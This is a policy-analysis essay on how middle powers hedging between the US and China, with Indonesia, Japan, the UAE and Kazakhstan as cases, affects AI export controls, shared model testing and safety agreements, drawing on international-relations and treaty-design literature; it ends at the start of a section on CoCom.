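# How middle-power hedging affects the feasibility of international AI safety coordination

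## What is hedging, and what does AI safety coordination ask of middle powers?

In international relations, a state hedges when it avoids committing fully to either of two rival powers and takes offsetting measures towards both, to insure itself against an uncertain future. Scholars at first applied the term mostly to Southeast Asian governments facing a rising China. Hedging now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many states depend on both American and Chinese technology, and most plans for making AI safer across borders need those states to act, for example by refusing a sale, accepting a foreign test result or keeping to a limit. Whether hedging makes these plans easier or harder to carry out depends a good deal on which states count as hedging, and scholars disagree about that.

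On 16 July 2026, Indonesia and 28 other governments signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China initiated. The next day in Shanghai, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that the country was still involved in Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains that it had discussed joining but had not joined. According to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026), the minister said the two initiatives were "not necessarily at odds" because they had different priorities.

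Analysts warned that WAICO membership could limit Indonesia's access to American AI models, according to *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026). A trade agreement that Indonesia signed with the United States in February 2026 also obliges Jakarta to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. The government still insisted that it would work with both sides, as *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026) reported.

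### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is a state with real economic, technological or diplomatic weight that cannot set the terms of the international system alone. In AI, only the United States and China are too powerful to count as middle powers, so the group is very mixed. It includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, which dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Kazakhstan, which has nothing comparable to withhold.

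Scholars disagree over whether "middle power" should describe what a state has or what it does. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, Kuik defines it by conduct. He uses "middle state" for any country that lies between competing big powers, and keeps "middle power" for those that can launch an initiative, turn it into regular cooperation with others, and make that cooperation affect how states deal with one another. A rich country that never launches an initiative would not qualify. Other writers on hedging avoid the question by using the term "secondary states", as Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) do in *Hedging as Risk Management*.

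The broad sense of "middle power" is more useful for AI, because a country can determine whether an export control works just by having the right factory on its soil, even if it has no diplomatic skill. But middle powers in this sense have little in common, so claims about all of them warrant suspicion.

### Four meanings of one word

Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* reviews the academic literature and finds at least four meanings of "hedging".

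In its simplest sense, hedging is a way to reduce a particular vulnerability. A country that imports its energy worries about supply cuts and price spikes, so it diversifies and gives up some profit to lower the risk. Øystein Tunsjø, who applied the idea to energy security, took it more or less directly from investment. This kind of hedging doesn't involve choosing sides, so a government that pays extra for a second source of AI chips is hedging even if both sources are American.

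Evelyn Goh defines hedging in more political terms, as cultivating a middle position between balancing, which means siding against a strong power, and bandwagoning, which means siding with it. Hedging usually involves the United States and China as well as the hedging state.

John Ciorciari examines how a state that wants a great power's help limits the risks of accepting it. Such a state takes part in security cooperation but will not support the patron's wars, bind itself to the patron's foreign policy positions or grant permanent bases. It does this because it fears both being drawn into the patron's conflicts (entrapment) and not getting the patron's help when it needs it (abandonment). Kei Koga similarly describes the motive for hedging as reducing the risks of either balancing or bandwagoning.

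Hedging most commonly means a mixture of engagement and deterrence, a usage Haacke considers the most troublesome. The state trades with the rising power and draws it into institutions while strengthening its own armed forces and its ties with other countries. One of Koga's six types, "conventional hedging", fits this usage because it combines military balancing with economic bandwagoning. Koga is one of several scholars who use the term in more than one sense.

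Kuik's version of the mixed approach has been the most influential. In Kuik's current definition, hedging is behaviour that seeks insurance when both stakes and uncertainty are high. The state actively signals that it is not taking sides, diversifies its ties without shutting anyone out, and pursues measures that counteract each other, so that it has something to fall back on if things go badly. Earlier work by Kuik, which Haacke summarises, sorted the measures by purpose. Some maximise returns:

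- economic pragmatism, or doing business wherever it pays
- binding engagement, which ties the great power into institutions and regular diplomacy
- limited bandwagoning, or selective partnership and deference

Others prepare for trouble, and Kuik calls these risk-contingency measures:

- economic diversification
- dominance denial, which uses non-military means to stop any one power from dominating
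- indirect balancing, which means defence partnerships and better weapons without a named enemy

Indonesia's conduct in July 2026 fits this scheme. WAICO offers training and infrastructure, which are returns, and the talks on Pax Silica keep a second option open. But the scheme may be too broad. Nearly every government wants both profit and security from the great powers, and Haacke doubts that many secondary states would fall outside the definition. Haacke and Ciorciari similarly object that if any combination of engagement and protection counts as hedging, then hedging is everywhere and the term is of little use.

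Darren Lim and Zack Cooper define hedging more strictly. In their account, a state hedges when it sends ambiguous signals about which great power it would align with and gives something up by doing so. A state values both its autonomy and an ally's protection, but must sacrifice some of one to get more of the other. Lim and Cooper exclude ordinary trade and diplomacy, so a country that sells palm oil to China while its army trains for war alongside American forces has not sent an ambiguous signal.

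### The same countries under different labels

Haacke compared studies of Southeast Asia, where most of this research began, and found that scholars who define hedging differently reach very different conclusions. Besides the writers above, the comparison includes Ian Tsung-Yen Chen and Alan Hao Yang, who look at whether a government's fear of China and its economic hopes of China favor different policies, and Ann Marie Murphy, who looks at how widely a country spreads its partnerships.

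| Scholar and date | Vietnam | Singapore | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2005 | Hedging, for want of other options | Hedging, with more faith in the US | Hedging, with more faith in the US |
| Ciorciari, 2010 | Non-aligned | Hedging, through limited alignment with the US | Tightly aligned with the US |
| Chen and Yang, 2013 | Not hedging | Hedging | Not hedging |
| Lim and Cooper, 2015 | Not hedging; an emerging US partner | Hedging | Not hedging; a resolute US ally |
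| Kuik, later 2010s | Heavy hedging | Heavy hedging | Moving towards light hedging |
| Murphy, 2017 | Hedging | No verdict reported | Bandwagoning for profit |
| Haacke, 2019 | Not assessed | Balancing | Not assessed |

Some of this disagreement arises because policy changed over time. The Philippines moved towards Beijing under President Duterte, and by the mid-2020s Kuik was describing it as stepping up its balancing against China. But Kuik and Murphy also disagreed about the same Duterte government: one called its policy light hedging and the other called it bandwagoning.

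Vietnam shows most clearly that scholars disagree about what counts as hedging, because they largely agree on the facts of the case. Hanoi deepened its defence ties with Washington as its quarrel with China in the South China Sea grew worse. Lim and Cooper read this as a growing signal of alignment and conclude that Vietnam was not hedging. Kuik read it as defiance within a hedge that also included deference.

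Whether hedging states weaken export controls or make good go-betweens therefore depends on which states count as hedgers. In Southeast Asia, Lim and Cooper count only Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while Kuik counts most of the region. A finding could easily hold for one group but not the other.

### Risks and threats

Haacke's remedy is to define hedging as a response to risks, whereas states balance or bandwagon in response to threats. A risk is something that might go wrong, which governments weigh by its likelihood and potential harm and try to head off early. A threat exists when another state already has the means to do harm and appears to intend it. To tell which response a state is making, Haacke looks at how its leaders describe the problem, what its military purchases and exercises are for, and whether its leaders have made clear whom they would turn to if the worst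 happened.

Haacke applied this to two countries with interests in the South China Sea. Malaysia was hedging. Its officials had spoken of a deliberate policy of not viewing China as a threat, its naval modernisation was modest, with no further submarines due until the 2030s, and nobody could tell whether in a crisis it would accommodate Beijing, call on Washington or rely on itself and its neighbours. Singapore's prime minister, by contrast, spoke in 2016 of international law and open sea lanes as matters of survival. The country ordered new submarines, let American surveillance aircraft operate from its territory, and built far deeper defence ties with the United States than with China. Haacke concluded that Singapore was balancing, although it was the one country that the comparative studies had consistently called a hedger.

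The distinction is a good one, but the evidence for it is hard to interpret because, as Haacke points out, small states have good reason not to name a great power as a threat. Singapore's classification rests partly on what its leaders implied in public, so a more discreet government with the same submarines might have been classified as a hedger.

If the distinction between risks and threats holds, hedging ends when a government decides that a risk has become a threat. A great power that wants other countries to choose a side therefore has to persuade them that relying on its rival is already a threat. Haacke and Ciorciari note that most studies of hedging consider only risks that come from states and set aside dangers such as terrorism, climate change and disease. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would belong with those dangers, so a government could hedge carefully between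 Washington and Beijing without having any policy on dangerous AI.

### Non-alignment, indecision and shopping around

Non-alignment only requires a state to refuse to join either camp, whereas hedging also requires offsetting measures as insurance. In practice the two overlap, partly because governments avoid the word "hedging" and call themselves neutral, non-aligned or equidistant instead. Ciorciari nevertheless distinguished them, classing Vietnam as non-aligned because it had no alignment to limit. A country report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) urged Indonesia to give up a "nonalignment" without strategy for a more ambitious "active alignment", in which it would try to bring the two powers into better agreement with each other. This is closer to brokerage, the influence a state gains by connecting parties that do not trust or deal with each other directly. A hedger may also act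 as a broker, but does not have to.

Hedging can look like indecision. Kuik considers this a misunderstanding that hedgers do little to correct, because announcing a hedge would tell a partner that they do not trust it and so create the risk they wanted to avoid. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since an unannounced strategy and confusion between ministries may leave the same evidence. Haacke and Ciorciari cite one study that found little in hedging beyond prudent diplomacy, and another that attributed it to bureaucratic discord and compromise. To address this problem, Haacke counts only a purposeful strategy of the leadership as hedging, which is sensible but requires evidence about intentions that outsiders seldom have.

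States also diversify for ordinary commercial reasons. Asia Times described Indonesia as working with American, Korean and Chinese partners on AI, including a laboratory with Tsinghua University in Beijing, to gain access to more technology and to depend less on any one foreign partner. The first aim is commercial, but the second is closer to insurance. Haacke argues that diversification has many motives and does not prove hedging by itself. A rough test, in the spirit of Tunsjø's investor, is whether the state gives anything up. A ministry that buys the cheapest model each year may end up with several suppliers without hedging, but it is hedging if it keeps paying for a worse model in case the better one becomes unavailable.

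### When states start and stop

Most of this work describes hedging, but Kuik (2026) tries to explain it in *Theorizing Hedging*. He argues that hedging is how states other than the great powers usually behave under uncertainty. In his theory, conditions in the international system largely explain why a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic factors explain why states hedge in different ways.

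Kuik's chapter on defence white papers suggests what to look for at each level: whether a government sees a direct and imminent threat, whether a suitable and reliable patron is available, and how the country's self-image and domestic politics shape its priorities. If this is right, outside pressure may push several states out of hedging at about the same time, for example when one power becomes much more menacing or the other much more dependable. It should have less effect on details such as which ministry signs which agreement. The theory also gives reason to doubt that a bloc leader can win hedgers over by demanding loyalty while leaving its own reliability in doubt, since an unreliable patron is one of the things states hedge against.

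### Three AI postures

Indonesia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) show how the definitions apply to AI. Japan and the UAE belong to Pax Silica. Neither had joined WAICO by September 2026, when RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups.

Indonesia hedges under most of the definitions. It spreads its dependence on foreign AI, stands between the two groupings, and mixes returns with insurance, as Kuik describes. It fits Ciorciari's definition less well because it accepted a duty to consult Washington about digital trade pacts, the kind of tie that a state practising limited alignment tries to avoid. Under Lim and Cooper's test, Indonesia's signals are ambiguous and the possible loss of American models is a real disadvantage. But the test concerns security, so the answer depends on whether AI counts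 as a security matter, and Airlangga called AI "a neutral and non-political tool".

Haacke did not count Malaysia's enthusiasm for Chinese infrastructure as hedging, because the government wanted the projects mainly for reasons other than reducing a security risk. Indonesia's recorded reasons for joining WAICO are training, infrastructure and a larger role in AI governance. By Haacke's test, its membership is not yet evidence of hedging, and someone would have to show that Jakarta also joined to protect itself.

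Most of the definitions exclude Japan, a treaty ally that hosts American bases. It holds no middle position, has accepted the commitments that Ciorciari's limited aligners refuse, and leaves little doubt about where it would turn in a crisis. Kuik places it among the countries deepening their measures against China. Yet Japan also trades heavily with China, and combining that trade with a US alliance closely resembles what Koga calls conventional hedging. Jeffrey Hornung has written of Japan's "hard hedge" against China. If hedging means reducing a vulnerability, a country can even hedge by taking a side, as when it joins Pax Silica, which covers critical minerals, to rely less on Chinese supplies.

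The UAE is harder to classify. Kuik lists it among the American allies that hedge, which seems fair given its whole foreign policy, since it has also joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. Taken alone, its AI memberships align it with Washington. Lim and Cooper would find no ambiguity in them and would turn to its military relations, while Haacke would first ask which security risk the Emirati government had in mind. A state can therefore hedge in general while aligning with one power on AI, or do the reverse. Kazakhstan may fall in between. It joined both groupings because it needs technology from both powers, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

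For AI coordination, the most workable definition of hedging is a shortened version of Kuik's, in which a state seeks insurance under uncertainty by avoiding full commitment to either power and taking offsetting measures towards both. This definition includes Indonesia and excludes Japan. Whether it includes the UAE depends, as it should, on the facts about Emirati dealings with China.

### What coordination requires of third states

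AI safety coordination covers at least three different activities, and they put a hedging state in quite different positions.

An export-control coalition is a group of supplier states that restrict sales of the same goods to the same targets. In AI, the goods are chips and the machines that make them. The link to safety is indirect. Supporters hope that control over computing hardware gives some control over who can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The controls also serve rivalry between states, and hedging states notice this. Members must give up sales and keep their rules in step. Suppliers outside the coalition must refrain from backfilling, which means selling the target what the members withhold. Countries that buy or transship the goods must prevent diversion, which means giving a forbidden user chips or remote access to them. The coalition's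 success depends heavily on chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can halt the rest of the chain.

In a shared evaluation regime, several states test AI models by common methods and accept or use each other's results. They need competent testers, access to the models and enough trust to share findings, some of which will be sensitive. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack produces information an attacker would want. The hardest part is acting on a bad result from another country's institute, perhaps about a product that a government's own firms already use.

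A safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit, pace or set conditions on the development or use of frontier AI. It has to bind the United States and China above all, because the leading developers are there. Other states matter mainly as places where someone could evade the agreement. They would have to refuse to host training runs that it forbids elsewhere, and might also have to report large data centres or let inspectors in.

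For a hedger, forms of coordination differ mainly in whether taking part means acting against one of the two powers. An export-control coalition always has a target, which for advanced chips is China, so a state can't join in earnest and still claim to take no side. Testing, at least in principle, targets neither power. A safety agreement restricts an activity wherever it takes place, and a hedger can join without offending either power if both sign it.

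That can change if a bloc leader requires members to stay out of its rival's arrangements. Taking part in even a technical exercise in model testing is then treated as a sign of loyalty to one bloc. RFE/RL reported that Washington was already signalling to Kazakhstan that it might not be able to stay in both groupings.

### Participation, depth and compliance

Such different arrangements can be compared by participation (who joins), depth (how much joining requires beyond what members would have done anyway), and compliance (whether members do what is required).

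Participation, compliance and depth don't mean much alone. If thirty governments signed a declaration in favour of safe AI that obliged them to do nothing, participation would be high and compliance perfect. A country with no chip industry could promise never to export chip-making machines and keep its promise. Both commitments would score low on depth, but depth is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on a guess about what the state would have done without the agreement.

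The number of members can be a misleading measure of participation. In an export-control coalition, one absent supplier at a chokepoint may matter more than twenty members who make nothing relevant. In a testing regime, the absence of a small country does little harm unless it has good testers or a large market. For a safety agreement, the non-members to worry about are those with the power supply and data centres to host what others have banned.

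Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States can be assessed on participation, depth and compliance. Indonesia has joined, so it meets the test of participation. The duty to consult Washington has some depth, since few governments would volunteer for it. Compliance is harder to judge. It depends first on whether WAICO is a digital trade pact that could jeopardise American interests, and the two governments might well disagree about that. If it is, compliance also depends on whether Indonesia consulted Washington before signing.

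Whether hedging is good or bad for coordination also depends on what the state would do instead. Critics of hedging tend to compare the hedger with a loyal ally, but a state under pressure to choose may choose the other side. For an American-led export-control coalition, an Indonesia that hedges is probably worse than one that aligns with Washington, and better than one that aligns with Beijing.

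## Through which mechanisms could hedging help or hurt coordination?

A hedging state that deals with both blocs can damage AI coordination by selling one bloc what the other withholds, or assist it by carrying messages between governments that have stopped talking to each other. Which effect matters more depends a good deal on whether the effort needs every state to cooperate or only one.

### How hedging can do harm

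Backfilling requires only a willing seller with a substitute to sell. If the members of an export-control coalition stop selling a certain machine to China, Chinese buyers will still want it and will pay more for it than before. A firm in a hedging state that makes a usable substitute then gains a larger and more profitable market. The coalition's own firms lose revenue while China still gets a usable machine, so they press their governments to relax the controls. The harm depends on how good the substitute is and how fast the outside firm can expand. Kazakhstan, for example, could not backfill chip-making machines however much it hedged, because it has no firm that can make them.

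Diversion can happen even in a country with no chip industry, because a company there can buy the chips legally before passing them on. The hedging government can enable this without approving of it, just by checking customers lightly. It has reason to do so because inspections cost money and strict policing on Washington's behalf looks to Beijing like taking a side. If the exporter responds by restricting sales to the whole country, it hurts honest buyers and makes Chinese suppliers more attractive.

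A hedging state can also weaken an arrangement by asking for softer terms as a condition of joining, such as an exemption, a long transition or vaguer wording. Organisers who badly want its signature may agree. If the same text applies to everyone, states that would have accepted strict terms get the softer ones too.

Hedging can hurt coordination even if the hedger always keeps its word, because its partners may doubt that it will. Governments rarely announce a hedge, so their partners cannot learn much from their declarations. Partners who expect a state to drop out in a crisis will share less with it and make fewer concessions themselves.

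The hedger's outside options make this worse. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) models two states that agree to cut tariffs from 100 percent. Each state gains by cheating while the other keeps to the deal, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. A 5 percent cut holds if each side can respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods, but even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures are specific to the model, but the logic that deeper deals need heavier penalties is general. A hedger is hard to penalise because it can turn to the other bloc for some of what its partners withdraw. If the logic carries over to AI, partners can sustain only a shallower deal with a hedger than with a state that has no such alternative,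 unless they find a penalty that the rival bloc can't offset.

### How hedging can help

Both blocs might want a limit on some dangerous use of AI but avoid proposing one for fear of looking weak. A state with working relations in both capitals can privately find out what each would accept and then propose the limit itself. A close ally of one side can also carry messages, but the other side will tend to assume that the ally's patron wrote them.

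Keeping channels open is a more modest role than brokering, since nobody has to reach a deal. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference where AI scientists from different parts of the world set priorities for safety research. Eileen Donahoe cited it as an example of what states can contribute without controlling frontier AI, at a panel described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A list of research priorities obliges no government to do anything, so its depth is close to zero, but it may still matter if officials later need to know whom to contact.

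Open channels also carry risks. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety work also makes AI more capable. Better methods for seeing how a model works, for example, may help people both supervise it and build more powerful applications. Each bloc therefore has reason to worry about what its rival learns through a state that talks to both.

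Neutral testing might ease that worry. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing safety advances through trusted intermediaries, or under rules for selective disclosure, to protect sensitive details. A hedging state could supply the testers, or the inspectors for a safety agreement, if both powers accepted them. Blomquist and colleagues also see a role for advanced AI countries outside the great-power rivalry as "safety entrepreneurs", but note that the countries with the most advanced AI are the ones competing.

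Middle powers have so far given their testers little authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union (EU). Almost none of the evaluation bodies it identified had the power to act on their findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. This is a bigger problem for domestic regulation than for neutral testing, because two rival governments could use a test result even if the tester could not enforce it. But a tester without legal powers depends on developers for access, and the developers are mostly American or Chinese.

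Hedgers can also make wide membership possible. If only American allies belong to a testing network, joining it looks like siding with the United States, and a cautious government stays away. Once a few hedgers have joined, membership is less of a sign of loyalty, and it is easier for other governments to join. Wide membership also leaves fewer places for what Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move their work to countries with lighter rules.

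### Tran's case for the states in between

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument that states between the blocs can turn their position into influence. It starts from the difficulty of understanding AI models. A large model calculates its answers using billions of numerical settings, and even someone with full access to those settings may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Most explanation tools are applied after the model has answered, and different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy, so Tran expects the opacity to last.

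If regulators cannot check a model by looking inside it, they have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators approve on the basis of trials without always fully knowing how the drugs work. People's trust in a model then depends on their trust in whoever runs the procedures. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A technically able state with ties to both, which Tran calls a "technological swing state", can offer to certify systems and translate between the two countries' rules. In return, it gains a say in what the rules are.

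Tran describes three strategies, each with a country as its example:

- *Delay and hedging.* The state puts off commitments that it could not reverse. South Korea did this when it obtained American waivers for its chip plants in China.
- *Selective alignment.* The state works with each power on particular tasks without joining its wider camp, as Singapore does in AI governance, where it offers audits and certification that outsiders can trust.
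- *Normative intermediation.* The state tries to change what governments think the rules are for. India used its G20 summit in 2023 to turn discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

These strategies affect coordination in quite different ways. A waiver gives South Korea time and bargaining power, but the coalition sees it as a gap in the controls. Certification that both blocs accept would help them cooperate. India's reframing may draw in developing countries that would otherwise see safety rules as a way to hold them back, or it may make safety a lower priority. Tran's theory concerns the influence of the state in the middle, but that state can gain influence without making anyone safer, and it may even have an interest in preserving the distrust that makes it useful.

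The argument also conflates two problems. Nobody can fully explain a model's reasoning, and neither great power can see everything its rival is doing. Solving the first problem would not solve the second, because a great power could still keep a fully explainable model in a secret data centre. A Singaporean auditor can't interpret a model any better than an American auditor can. The Singaporean's advantage is that they work for neither side, which helps only if both sides grant access.

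The evidence is thin for such a broad claim. Tran chose three technically capable states and did not compare them with states that tried to act as brokers and failed. The study does not measure whether any of the strategies changed the outcome of a negotiation or made an AI system safer. Tran acknowledges that the cases are selective, omitting Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates among others, and that the paper offers no complete causal theory. Tran also does not assume that the three governments pursued these strategies deliberately, so the strategies may not qualify as hedging under Haacke's definition, which counts only purposeful ones.

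### When one state is enough and when it takes all of them

How much a single hedger matters depends on how states' contributions combine. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested three rules that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had set out earlier. Under summation, contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, as when several landowners each build a stretch of the same sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories search for the same vaccine.

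The chance of success depends heavily on how many states must cooperate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that five states each cooperate independently with probability 0.8. If success takes all five, its probability is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If one is enough, the effort fails only when all five refuse, so the probability of success is above 0.99. Cases that require two, three or four states resemble summation with a target, in which contributions add up and the effort succeeds once there are enough of them.

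| Success takes | Five independent states at 0.8 | One of them drops to 0.4 | All five always choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| At least four | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| At least three | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| At least one | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.80 |

How much a hedging state hurts coordination depends on how many states must cooperate. If one of five states becomes half as likely to cooperate, the chance of success halves when the effort needs all five, but hardly changes when it needs only one.

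How much hedging weakens export controls depends on whether suppliers can replace one another. If five states make interchangeable versions of a machine, all five must refuse to sell, because the buyer needs only one willing supplier. A single refusal can stop production if each state instead controls a different input that production requires. A coalition that controls such an input can therefore tolerate many hedgers, at least until one of them learns to make it. The harm from diversion is closer to cumulative, since each smuggled shipment adds to the buyer's computing power and a small leak does limited harm.

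Shared testing involves all three rules. Discovering that a model is dangerous is a best-shot contribution, since one good institute can do it. Blomquist and colleagues put common standards for safety assessment under summation because such standards need many contributors. But if a company could offer a dangerous model from any country, removing it from use would depend on the least willing government, which is the weakest-link rule.

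A safety agreement looks most like the weakest-link case. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about AI development in general, arguing that unsafe work anywhere could create risks for everyone, much as a disease can spread across borders. Only states able to host frontier development can be the weakest link.

States also have different incentives under each rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer expected people to free ride, leaving the work to others, least often under the weakest-link rule, where one person's shirking spoils the result for all, and most often under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. The finding is mildly encouraging for safety agreements, but it assumes that everyone wants the effort to succeed. A hedger that sells to China may refuse to cooperate because it prefers the export controls to fail, rather than because it is free riding.

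The assumption that states choose independently is also unrealistic. If all five always choose alike, the probability of success is 0.80 in every row. This correlation greatly improves the odds when the effort needs all five states, but lowers them when one is enough, because the other four no longer serve as backups. Kuik's theory gives a reason to expect some correlation, since outside pressure may push several states out of hedging at about the same time. A disaster could do the same. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

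States can deliberately link their choices in this way. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies a milder version of the weakest-link problem and shows that states can design institutions that need no outside enforcer and still leave them better off than if each chose alone.

Backfilling has the opposite effect. When one supplier refuses a sale, the customer offers more to the next, so one state's restraint makes another's defection more likely. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five states defects each time, and they take turns. Each state still cooperates four times out of five, but the five never all cooperate at once, so the probability of success is zero. A coalition of fairly reliable suppliers can therefore have a probability of success far below 0.33 if its members compete for the same customer.

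### What waiting is worth

Tran regards delay as a rational way for a state to protect itself against a commitment it might regret. A second invented example shows when a state benefits from delaying and what it takes to end the delay.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to join bloc A. Joining now is worth 10 if A's technology prevails and −6 if it does not, since the state is then committed to the losing system. Waiting reduces its payoff by 1 but lets it decide once the result is known. It can then join A for the same 10, or stay out and get 0.

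Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that A's technology prevails. The two choices are worth:

- joining at once: 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6
- waiting: 10*p* − 1

Joining at once is at least as good as waiting only if the state puts A's chances at 5/6 or higher. At even odds, joining is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4, so the state waits even though it expects to gain by joining.

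The prize of 10 does not affect this decision, because a latecomer also gets it. The state joins at once only if the loss from waiting is greater than the expected loss from a wrong commitment, which is 6(1 − *p*), or 3 at even odds. An exclusivity demand works by increasing the loss from waiting. The bloc leader might threaten to cut off the state's chips for as long as it stays in the rival's arrangements, or announce that latecomers will not get in. A larger prize would hurry the state only if the leader reserved it for those who join early.

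The leader could also reduce the loss from a wrong choice by letting members keep some of their ties with the other bloc, which is nearly the opposite of demanding exclusivity. If those ties cut the loss from 6 to below 2, the state would join at once at even odds, without a threat.

A leader can also lose members by issuing an ultimatum. If the state can no longer wait, it must choose between joining now and staying out for good, and it joins only if it puts A's chances above 3/8. A state that puts them at 1/4 would have waited and joined later if A prevailed, but under an ultimatum it stays out. In practice it might even join the rival, an option the example omits. The example also assumes that the contest ends with a clear winner, which may never happen in AI.

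A state that joins one bloc under pressure, and sees even odds that it has backed the wrong side, has reason to keep some quiet links with the other bloc, perhaps by leaving a contract in place or being lenient with a reseller. Barrett (2000) notes that states choose whether to sign environmental treaties and, because international enforcement is sometimes weak, whether to comply with them. A demand for exclusivity affects the decision to sign. Unless the bloc's leader can also monitor and penalise members, the demand may increase participation but reduce compliance.

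### Wide membership or demanding terms

Barrett's earlier work suggests that organisers may have to choose between attracting many states and asking much of them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would either include many countries but require little of them, or require much but include few. A country benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it joins, so the more an agreement demands, the more tempting it is to stay out. According to VoxEU, climate negotiations have since confirmed the prediction "with depressing regularity".

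Downs and colleagues use the Mediterranean Plan, an effort to clean up the sea, as an example of how softer terms can make an agreement ineffective. The participating states reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. Good compliance figures can conceal this kind of failure. Downs and colleagues compare them to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. Middle powers' own AI rules have a somewhat similar weakness. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI safety governance, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

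A coalition could respond by admitting only states that will seldom want to break the rules, which would usually mean leaving hedgers out. Downs and colleagues raise this possibility because the remaining members could then set and enforce stricter terms. But they write that "we do not know" whether organisers must choose between broad membership and deep cooperation.

A broad agreement is sometimes better than a stricter one with fewer members. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) models a treaty that every country joins, with terms as demanding as full membership allows. Under a somewhat weaker assumption about how rational states are, countries often do better with this treaty than with a stricter one that only some of them join. This favours including hedgers wherever their absence would leave a serious gap, as it would in a safety agreement if they could host frontier training.

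Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can accept different levels, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. An AI agreement could then require one state to refuse sales of machines and a hedging state only to check who buys its chips, without weakening the other members' commitments.

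Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, but that tailoring a separate deal to each state takes more negotiating. Tailoring works better when states' contributions add up, because a hedger that does half as much is still useful. When success depends on every state, half a commitment from a country that can supply a banned machine may be worth nothing.

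*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* provides the best evidence on which terms deter states from joining treaties. It examines more than 200 global environmental treaties and finds that specific obligations reduce participation, whereas monitoring and enforcement provisions do not. If AI followed the same pattern, hedgers would object more to precise duties than to inspections. The pattern may not hold for AI, because inspecting a data centre may expose commercial and military secrets in a way that measuring river pollution does not, and few environmental treaties ask a state to act against a great power. The study also covers only treaties that governments concluded, so enforcement plans that were certain to deter states may never have entered the sample.

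Some penalties can be enforced without the great powers. Downs and colleagues describe how limits on oil discharges from tankers failed for more than two decades, with discharges at least several times the legal level. In 1978 governments began to require that tankers carry separate ballast tanks. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. A hedging state with a large market could similarly refuse any AI model without a safety certificate, wherever it came from.

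AI developers might find such a rule easier to get around than the tanker owners did. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each country. They also report a reply, based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that when a safety measure applies to the model itself, making a different version for each market is expensive, so the strict version tends to become the global one. Hedging states would therefore have to base any certificate they require on tests of the model, and enough of them would have to require it for developers to care about losing sales there.

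## Did hedging by equipment-making countries weaken chip export controls?

Hedging by equipment-making countries did weaken chip export controls, mostly because allied rules covered less than American ones and to a lesser degree because they came later. It hardly mattered for the most advanced chipmaking machine, which China has never been able to buy. Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from buying the machines that make advanced AI chips, and has needed the help of allies that also make such equipment and wanted to keep their customers. It faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when it worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed on goods they would not sell to communist countries.

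### How CoCom handled reluctant states

CoCom, whose members were Japan and most of NATO, operated from 1950 to 1994. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and each government then enforced the lists under its own law.

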